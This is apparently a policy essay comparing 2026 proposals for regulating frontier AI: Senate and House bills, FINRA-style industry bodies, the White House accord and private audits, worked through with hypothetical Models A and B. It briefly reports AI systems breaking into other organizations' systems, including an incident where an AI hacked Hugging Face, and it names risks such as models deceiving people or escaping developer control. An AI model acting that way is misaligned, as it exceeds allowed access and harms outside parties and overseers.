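In September, Senate negotiators worked on a plan that resembles Anthropic's in outline. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described a draft that would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks,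 such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

A duty of care and a blocking power take effect at different times. Lawyers usually argue over a duty of care after something has gone wrong, when a court asks whether the company took reasonable precautions. The senators discussed applying it earlier by letting the commerce secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). For Model A's developer, that would mean producing a safety file on request.

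In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) reported a broader split over how far the bill should go.

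Overriding state laws is also contentious. ARI and its co-signers asked the Senate to set a minimum standard and let the states go further. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, and only for the functions that Congress took over. A bill with a duty of care and a weak power to block could leave the country with weaker rules than it has now, since it might cancel parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

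The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and their talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, introduced by Hawley and Blumenthal in 2025, does have a text. It would set up a seven-year federal testing programme and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty as at least $1 million for each day of violation. A full year of violation would cost Model A's developer at least $365 million, or about 18% of its annual revenue. The bill makes testing compulsory, which is less than a licence unless the developer also has to pass the tests. BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action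 as referral to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November, Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reported that he called the ban a priority for the Congress that meets in January. The ban would be narrower than the bill he and Sanders had introduced two months earlier.

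### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The earlier House bill, H.R. 10538, which its sponsors unveiled on 23 September 2026, goes much further than the Senate draft. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that beats humans at most mental tasks or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

For systems below that level, the bill combines a pause with a licensing regime. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more would stop at once. It would resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a model and get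 final approval before releasing it to the public. The bill would therefore license both the developer, through the charter, and the model, through the final approval.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published before the full text, Sanders and Casar proposed penalties that include up to 20 years in prison, which they compared to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could also face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

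The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason magazine objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This is a serious drafting problem because most capable models can deceive someone in some circumstances. Without a measurable threshold for each trait, the department would have to ban nearly everything or choose which violations to ignore. The sponsors' early summary had a similar problem in defining superintelligence as matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks. Later descriptions of the bill refer only to exceeding human performance.

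Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also signed the ARI letter, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law and, like S. 2938, will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

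### Model A under the two designs

Suppose that one of these plans had become law before Model A's developer began training.

| Step | Anthropic's framework | H.R. 10538 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer exceeds the compute and revenue thresholds | Model A exceeds the compute threshold, so the developer must wait for the department and its rules |
| Safety file | The developer publishes its safety framework, a report on Model A and regular risk reports | The developer gets a charter and submits its plans before it builds Model A |
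| Independent test | An outside evaluator examines Model A and publishes a review | The department reviews Model A |
| Decision | The release goes ahead unless the agency finds one of the four violations | The release needs the department's approval |
| Conditions | The developer keeps the safeguards that made the risk acceptable | The department's rules would set them |
| Monitoring | The developer reports on its risks every six months and on incidents within 15 days | The department watches for dangerous abilities at every stage |
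| Withdrawal | In extreme cases, the agency or a court restricts access | The department supervises the removal of dangerous abilities |
| Appeal | Fast-track court review | Presumably the usual route for challenging a federal agency |

The two plans treat the biology score differently. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator judges the risk that remains after safeguards. If Model A could help someone make a biological weapon but its filters reliably keep customers from getting that help, the evaluator can call the remaining risk acceptable and the model can stay on sale. H.R. 10538 bans the ability itself, so even with good filters, the developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from Model A, perhaps by retraining it without some of the biology data. The model might then be less useful to medical researchers.

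I expect the stricter test to hold up better if someone steals the weights, because a thief can remove the filters but can't easily add knowledge the model never had. Anthropic's framework requires strong security to guard against the same danger.

If the filters turn out to be weak, either plan can stop Model A. The department would refuse approval before the public used it, while under Anthropic's framework the evaluator might discover the problem only after release.

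Model B would also need the department's approval, since 5×10^25 is above the bill's threshold. Under Anthropic's framework, whether these duties apply depends on how much the developer earns or spends, so a small company could release Model B's weights without any of them.

### Release, training and internal use

A rule that covers only release lets a developer train a dangerous model and use it inside the company. Two of Anthropic's four risks can arise this way, because a model with no customers can still escape its developer's control or speed up the design of its successors. Anthropic would require developers to report on internal models that are substantially riskier than those they sell, and to protect them from theft. But the blocking powers it suggests apply to deployment and are a poor fit for a model used only inside the company. ARI and its co-signers asked for more examination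 of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

H.R. 10538 would apply earlier, requiring a developer to submit its plans before starting work, though the department would then have no test scores to consider.

A California bill introduced in December 2026 would regulate internal use directly. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the share of its compute that a very large developer could use for frontier AI research. The developer would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a model's weights before using the model to automate that research. During the wait, it could still sell access to the model. This reverses the usual order, in which a company tries a model on its own staff before releasing it to the public. Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they think it could slow AI development,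 and they advised one of its sponsoring organizations. The bill is at an early stage in the legislature, and its limits would apply from April 2027.

Enforcing such a rule would be harder than checking a release. Anyone can see that a company has launched a product, but an inspector would need access to its computing records to tell research from customer service. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the London-based campaign group ControlAI, proposes a partial solution. A regulator would require one licence to train a model above a compute threshold, another to run a large data centre, and a third to expand an approved model's abilities. Because data-centre operators would also answer to the regulator, it would not have to rely on developers alone to learn about training runs. No country has adopted the plan.

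In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed giving the government a power to stop developers. This power burdens developers less than ControlAI's licences, since they can proceed without asking permission, but it demands more of the government, which has to notice the danger and act in time. The committee's recommendations do not bind the British government, which normally replies to such reports within two months.

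## A supervised industry body on the model of US securities regulation

The British committee's plan would work only if someone in government noticed a dangerous model in time, and the people best able to notice mostly work for the companies that build the models. A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) is one way to use their knowledge. Several plans from 2026 would copy FINRA, the SRO for American stockbrokers.

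### How FINRA works

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), then a law student at Harvard, proposes regulating AI on the model of FINRA, the brokerage industry body that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Thomas explains that every brokerage firm must join FINRA because it has nowhere else to register. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and fees from the industry give it a budget of about $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC’s.

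Compulsory membership stops a firm from shopping around for easier rules, because a broker that dislikes FINRA's rules has to leave the business. Stock exchanges are SROs too, but a company can choose which exchange to list its shares on. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that the exchange wants to require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. If these become listing rules, a company that dislikes them can list somewhere else.

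FINRA's board had 12 public governors and 10 industry governors in July 2026. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must work for one or have done so recently. In November, Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, which would undo a safeguard that followed a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. Anyone who wants "a FINRA for AI" may soon have to specify whether its board would have a public or an industry majority.

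The board's rules cover, for example, how brokers treat customers, supervise staff and prevent money laundering. A major rule change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them on its own initiative.

FINRA's examiners inspect member firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently expel it, and an expelled firm can no longer operate as a broker. The firm can appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC and the courts. Enforcement may become more favorable to firms. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* describes FINRA as open to outside recommendations that could give firms more transparency and make it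 easier to earn credit for cooperating.

FINRA mostly licenses firms and the people who work for them, and does not approve each trade in advance. Most of the AI proposals would adopt FINRA's structure but have the SRO check each new frontier model before release.

### The case for copying it

To judge whether a model is safe, a regulator needs to know how the company trained and tested it. Much of this information is secret, and the company's engineers have never written some of it down. Thomas proposes that the companies lend some of those engineers to the committees that write the rules. The law professor Kevin Frazier also thinks that the government is badly equipped to detect the risks of frontier models or to judge the companies' safeguards, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

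Government salaries make it hard to hire such people directly. In a second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. An SRO with 200 of them would spend $200 million a year on their pay. If a dozen member companies split this evenly, each would owe about $17 million, less than 1% of the revenue of Model A's developer.

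An SRO could also move faster than an agency. If testers found that Model A's biology test was too easy, a body with FINRA's procedure for minor changes could replace the test at once, and the supervising agency could reverse the change later. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that a FINRA for AI may be right because frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. A year earlier, the same publication had run an article that argued for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies, calling them an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

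The case for an SRO also rests partly on antitrust law. If the heads of the leading AI companies privately agreed to hold back their next models for three months, they could face a lawsuit, because competitors may not normally agree to restrict what they sell. FINRA's legal status lets rival brokers agree on common standards without that risk, and Thomas wants Congress to give AI companies similar protection. The antitrust risk is a good reason to prefer an SRO to voluntary cooperation, but a poor reason to prefer one to an FAA for AI. A public licensing agency would also solve the problem, because companies that obey the same government rule are not making a deal with each other.

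The events of June 2026 gave Thomas a newer argument. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, but could not remove the governors of a private SRO. Thomas would let only the SRO's board remove them and would give them staggered terms of more than four years. A president with a grudge against one developer could then replace the head of the supervising agency but not the people who run the SRO. The protection would be partial because the agency could still veto the SRO's rules. Thomas would therefore also limit the subjects on which the agency can edit those rules, require it to give reasons, and let courts review disputes.

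Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same money, pay and speed, but says that it does not do so in practice. One partial exception is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It charges those banks fees to fund itself and sets its pay outside the normal civil-service scale, though still far below $1 million. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us ...*, draws the opposite lesson from finance, and would allow SROs a narrow role but not let them replace public oversight.

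### Thomas, Google and Hassabis compared

In June, two months after Thomas's first article, Google published the white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to that article and calls the new body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. On 14 July, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Thomas, Google and Hassabis all want the industry to pay for the body and the federal government to supervise it.

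Google's examples of existing bodies include FINRA, the American Medical Association, and the organization that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid. The American Medical Association is an odd choice, because doctors can practise without joining it and state boards issue their licences. An AI body that companies could also decline to join would lack the compulsory membership that makes FINRA work.

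The plans differ over who has to join. Thomas would include any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The supervising agency would update this threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it in their own favor. Google would also start at 10^26 FLOP, but wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the FARO itself to quickly replace that threshold with a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Hassabis would have the new body choose benchmarks instead of a compute threshold, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as frontier.

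Model A would probably fall under any of these rules. Model B is too small for Thomas's threshold but could qualify as frontier under Hassabis's plan if it scored well on the benchmarks. Hassabis would apply the same rules to open and closed models, so the new body could check Model B before its weights spread.

Google's plan is the mildest at first. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed the framework. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could respond to their findings before they finished the report, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and safeguards. If its framework allowed the release, Model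 A's developer could sign the attestation and release the model the same day. This is close to a national version of California's disclosure law with Illinois's annual audit added. Google says that auditors could later test the models themselves, once good standards exist, but it does not spell out a power to refuse a release.

Hassabis would start with voluntary tests of the models. Developers would share a model with the new body "up to 30 days before release". Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes this as at least 30 days, but "up to" sets a maximum, so a developer could comply by sharing a model two days before launch. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

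Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States, which would turn the voluntary review into a licence for each model. The essay gives no date for this change and does not identify who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary review but told Kahn's readers that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

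The essay adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. A coordinated slowdown needs protection from antitrust law more than anything else in the three plans, but Hassabis does not discuss such protection.

Thomas's design is the strictest. Congress would make membership compulsory from the start, and every frontier model would have to pass the SRO's safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff would use it. In this respect the SRO would reach further than the public agency in Anthropic's framework.

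Thomas also worries that an SRO would write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. Under his plan, the supervising agency could ask the SRO for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. He thinks companies would rather write the rule themselves than leave it to the agency. Every new rule would need the agency's approval, partly to satisfy the constitutional limits on private power.

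In April Thomas wanted Congress to create a new agency to supervise the industry body. By July he preferred to build the supervisor inside the Commerce Department, from the part of CAISI that evaluates frontier models. Google would accept the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department in that role. CAISI has the relevant experience, but it was poorly placed to take on a larger role that summer. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reported that CAISI was believed to have lost influence in the administration's internal fights.

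Thomas also changed his proposal for funding the SRO. In the April article, he proposed charging AI companies directly. In the July article, he proposed charging the firms that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. This would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer, and the use of foreign models on American servers would help fund it. The law would set a minimum as well as a maximum for this funding, so the industry could not underfund its regulator.

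### Model A under Thomas's design

Model A is above Thomas's threshold, so its developer has to join the SRO. The April article gives a closely matching example, in which a developer whose model scores above a set level on a biology benchmark must run a specified group of further tests and submit the results. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to add safeguards or the SRO blocks the release.

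Suppose the further tests show that Model A's filters stop most dangerous requests but miss some. The SRO's examiners, who work separately from the staff who design the tests, can review the scores, the developer's choice of training data, and its plans for monitoring the model after release. They conclude that the safeguards fall short.

The developer disagrees, perhaps because it thinks the model's answers to the missed requests contained nothing that isn't in a biology textbook. The dispute first goes to a settlement process. The developer might agree to improve the filters and to answer detailed biology questions only for researchers whose identity it has checked, after which the examiners would test Model A again. Thomas expects most disputes to end at about this stage. Model A has not passed while the dispute lasts, so the developer loses sales every week and has a strong reason to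 settle.

If the two sides cannot agree, the SRO holds a formal hearing. The developer can appeal the result to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Thomas gives no deadlines for these stages, which is a gap because a model can become outdated within months. Some of the governors hearing the appeal would come from the industry. Those from rival companies might want to keep Model A off the market, or they might treat it leniently because they will need the same leniency for their own models next year. The independent majority limits both problems, but Thomas proposes no rule requiring rivals to recuse themselves.

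If the SRO fails to act and the developer releases Model A with its weak filters, the supervising agency can enforce the rules against the developer itself, seeking a large fine or the suspension of the model. It can also punish the SRO for neglecting its duty. Thomas hopes that the threat alone will usually be enough, and that competitors will push the SRO to act because they want their rivals to face the same scrutiny.

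The agency can step in only if it notices the failure, which requires technical staff of its own. This brings back part of the staff shortage that an SRO is supposed to solve. Giving the agency CAISI's evaluators would help. The agency would also need fewer experts to check the SRO's work than to test every model itself, but it would still need some very good ones.

Model B's developer would stay outside the SRO. Under Thomas's plan, companies that deploy open-weight models answer to the supervising agency and have no vote on the SRO's rules. The agency could test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those it approves. A company offering a registered model to customers would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. This could work for a bank or a cloud provider, but it would not stop an individual who downloads Model B at home. Thomas accepts that any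 such system will cover businesses better than individuals.

### The Bessent plan and the stalled order

Three days after Hassabis's essay, news came out that the White House was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was partly a response to complaints about how the government had handled Fable and GPT-5.6. It would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards. The banks wanted to reduce the risk of AI cyberattacks. The report did not specify how the body would be funded, what tests it would run or what the SEC's exact role would be.

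The SEC is a strange choice to oversee tests of AI models for biological threats. Kahn explains the choice by saying that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations (SROs). However, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises one for the electricity grid. Thomas credits the SEC with long experience overseeing SROs but objects that it lacks the technical knowledge and secure facilities to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

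For a few weeks the idea had unusually broad support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's version, and Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who had helped to derail the signing ceremony for the June order, preferred it to direct government regulation. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted the new body running before the end of the year.

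In August the administration circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for companies with state-of-the-art models, but the draft had stalled by 28 August (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*; Hess 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). An order could only have started the process. Thomas thinks Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory, give the SRO's rules legal force and protect safety cooperation from antitrust suits. Until then, he suggests, the president could set up an early version using the Defense Production Act, which permits certain voluntary agreements between companies. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met its standards.

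Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called Trump during the week of 17 August to raise concerns about a national AI regulator, according to a Politico report summarized in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). The call came around the time of the order's troubles, though that does not show it caused them. Two options remained in early September, the FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's for films. No law requires American studios to have their films rated. Under a similar scheme, Model A's developer could skip the rating, or release the model for sale even if it received the worst one.

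### Separate standards and secret findings

In July Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy researchers, proposed changes to the FINRA model before anyone built it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, they call a FINRA-inspired body a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem. But they think that companies paying for their own evaluation looks too much like the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. A public majority on the board does not fully reassure them, since public governors can also develop conflicts of interest.

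They would therefore divide the work among different institutions, with separate funding for each part:

- A standards body would decide what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies could pay for this.
- The companies would pay for shared testing tools, possibly through MLCommons, an engineering group that maintains common benchmarks. Everyone's results would then be comparable.
- Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. One possibility is to pair the RAND Corporation, which has long experience with classified research, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

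For Model A, this would mean that the people who set the passing score on the biology test are independent of the model's developer. The developer might have paid for the software that runs the test, but someone else would run the test and interpret the result. Any funding agreement would also guarantee evaluators access to the company's models, including unreleased ones, so that the company could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. At present, evaluators see a model only if its developer lets them, usually under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time.

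Nguyen and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet certify a model with much confidence. Benchmarks become too easy, results often omit their uncertainty, and a model can change after the test. They would first certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and say openly that early evaluations are provisional. Google also begins with processes. Hassabis's compulsory stage depends more on the tests, because each model passes or fails. The council proposal does not settle who could stop Model A if the evaluators thought it was dangerous.

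Their other main concern has no parallel at FINRA. A tester's report on exactly how Model A helps with a biological weapon could help someone make one, whereas publishing a broker's hidden losses mostly hurts the broker. A regulator with early access to every frontier model would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

Too much secrecy could turn the regulator into a branch of the intelligence services without their usual protections. If it had too little access to secret information, it might leave dangerous abilities unexamined, and the United States could first learn of them from an adversary. Nguyen and colleagues would have a small group of intelligence officials advise on threats without writing the tests. They would also set three levels of disclosure. The public would see a rating for Model A, its developer would see the confidential findings, and only people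 with security clearances would see the details of the dangerous ability. They want these levels fixed from the beginning because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits. The White House's refusal to release its own seven-page framework that autumn makes that worry look sensible.

Secret evidence is hard to combine with Thomas's appeals. If the most important findings about Model A are classified, its developer may have to contest a decision without seeing the reasons for it, and some of the governors hearing the case may lack clearance too. Google would let the FARO's employees hold clearances, but that doesn't help the developer. Foreign nationals generally cannot get clearances, and frontier developers employ many of them. A workable law would need something like a cleared lawyer or technical expert to examine the evidence for the developer.

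### What company executives would control

The proposals give companies very different amounts of power over their regulator.

| Proposal | Company seats on the board | Other influence |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | One for each member company, alongside independent directors | Companies lend research and safety staff to committees that write audit rules |
| Thomas, July | A minority, which the member companies elect | Companies lend staff to the committees that draft rules |
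| Google | Some, with no number given | The FARO can base rules on industry best practice |
| Hassabis | Some, with an independent majority | The body consults companies on its tests at first |
| Bessent plan | Not public | AI companies and Wall Street firms help set standards |
| Draft executive order | Not public | Not public |
| Nguyen and colleagues | None proposed | Companies fund shared testing tools and lend engineers to build them |

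In his essay, Hassabis mentions board seats for independent experts and open-source representatives. In his interview with Axios, he also mentions government representatives, seats for industry and an independent majority. He would like the independent members to include winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Thomas thinks board members need judgment and a willingness to challenge companies, and compares the ideal governor to an activist investor. None of the plans reserves a seat for a chief executive.

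Between April and July, Thomas dropped the idea of giving every company a seat. With a dozen members, such a board would need at least 14 independent governors, and so at least 26 seats, to give the independents the two- or three-seat majority he now wants. Elections also make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurts its competitors. He would still allow each founding company its own seat for a transitional period if that were necessary to get the law passed.

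The companies would have more power on the July board than their minority of seats suggests. A candidate for an independent seat would need the support of most of the industry governors and most of the sitting independent governors. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but with ten industry governors on the board, any five could keep out a critic by withholding their votes. The supervising agency could not seat a candidate they had blocked, though it could veto one the board had elected.

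The companies would have less control over the first independent governors, because no board would exist yet to vote on them. Thomas proposes that Congress either name them in the law or leave the choice to a committee with members from the industry, the supervising agency, civil society and politics.

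## Voluntary commitments and private auditors

Most of those plans would still put a government agency above the industry body, and a president could pressure the agency. Some people would rather leave safety rules to the companies, with boards overseeing them and outside auditors checking them. On 29 September 2026 the White House agreed to roughly this arrangement with six of the largest AI companies.

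### The case for leaving safety to the companies

A company's engineers see its training data, failed tests and internal accidents before anyone else. Some of this year's best-known accidents became public because the developers disclosed them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four Anthropic cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. President Trump, who opposes federal AI legislation, made a similar argument more bluntly, telling reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

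Companies can also change their methods faster than an agency or an industry body can. If someone publishes a new way around a model's filters on Monday, the developer can add it to its tests by Friday.

The political argument draws on the events of June. The James Madison Institute fears that the White House will have leverage over a model's answers, and an auditor who reports only to a company's board gives it none. But this is really an argument for taking powers away from the White House, and the September accord left those powers in place, so the Commerce Department could still send another developer a letter like the one about Fable.

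Companies that regulate themselves can still be sued. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its public share offering. Shareholders can also sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, though such suits rarely succeed.

The people who know about a danger often aren't the ones who decide what to do about it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff and auditors could help. It would help less with competitive pressure, since directors also worry about losing customers to a faster rival.

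The companies can already agree on methods through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The forum also helps members share information about threats, but it has no legal power to inspect a member or stop a release.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has one page of text and one page for signatures. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now includes the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the accord's premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

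The accord has four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
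- **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means nobody can take the signers to court for breaking it. The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty, though it says lawmakers may eventually want to write the measures into law. A company that lied to its customers about an audit might still break existing laws against deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but the following Sunday he named its chairman as one of the leaders of his new Super Intelligence Force, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump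 unveils AI task force*.

Under the accord, the auditor checks only whether a company's controls work. The accord does not specify how much risk is too much, so a company could have excellent controls, learn from them that its model is dangerous, and release it anyway without failing the audit. The results go to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to publish them or show them to the government.

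The accord had no dates for two months, until the companies met the task force on 3 December and set some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Part of the accord | What the companies agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
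| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding.

Before December, most of the visible activity came from the government. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Anthropic had already chosen the consulting firm Accenture for outside safety evaluations ten days before the signing (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic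 picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*).

The Cato Institute, which had criticized the government's informal control of releases, preferred the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

### When the company pays its auditor

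Suppose Model A's developer pays an auditor $5 million a year and can replace it at any time. The auditor might lose the contract if it writes a harsh report, and other developers would hear about it. A lenient report would hurt the auditor only if there were a disaster and someone traced it back to the audit. Even an honest auditor can respond to this pressure by agreeing to look at fewer things or by giving the client the benefit of the doubt on a close question.

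The accord does nothing to change these incentives. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditing firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them. It could also test a narrow set of safeguards and write a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business ties and an independent review of the auditors' own work.

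Desai's company sells audits of this kind, so such rules would probably help its business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also written by an auditor who would probably benefit, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The argument is still a good one, because a thorough audit takes longer and costs more, and a company that only needs to say it has hired an auditor has little reason to pay for that extra work.

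Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator shows how hard it is to define independence. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to help other businesses adopt Claude, so it earns money from the success of the products it evaluates. A strict independence rule might disqualify Accenture, but a rule that excluded every firm with business ties to AI companies would also exclude many of the firms large enough to do the work.

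### Giving private checks more force

OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint includes an outside evaluator but does not let it block a release. The evaluator's influence would therefore depend on who reads its findings and what they can do about them. A government with emergency powers could act on a bad report, and an insurer could raise its premiums. If only the developer reads the report, the arrangement is close to the accord.

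Another approach is to reward companies that pass a private audit. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies, later called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year.

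Dean Ball's plan for private governance offers certified developers similar protection, which they lose if they behave recklessly or deceitfully. To address the incentive problem, Ball would require certifiers to hold a government licence too. A certifier that ignores its clients' violations can lose its licence and therefore its business.

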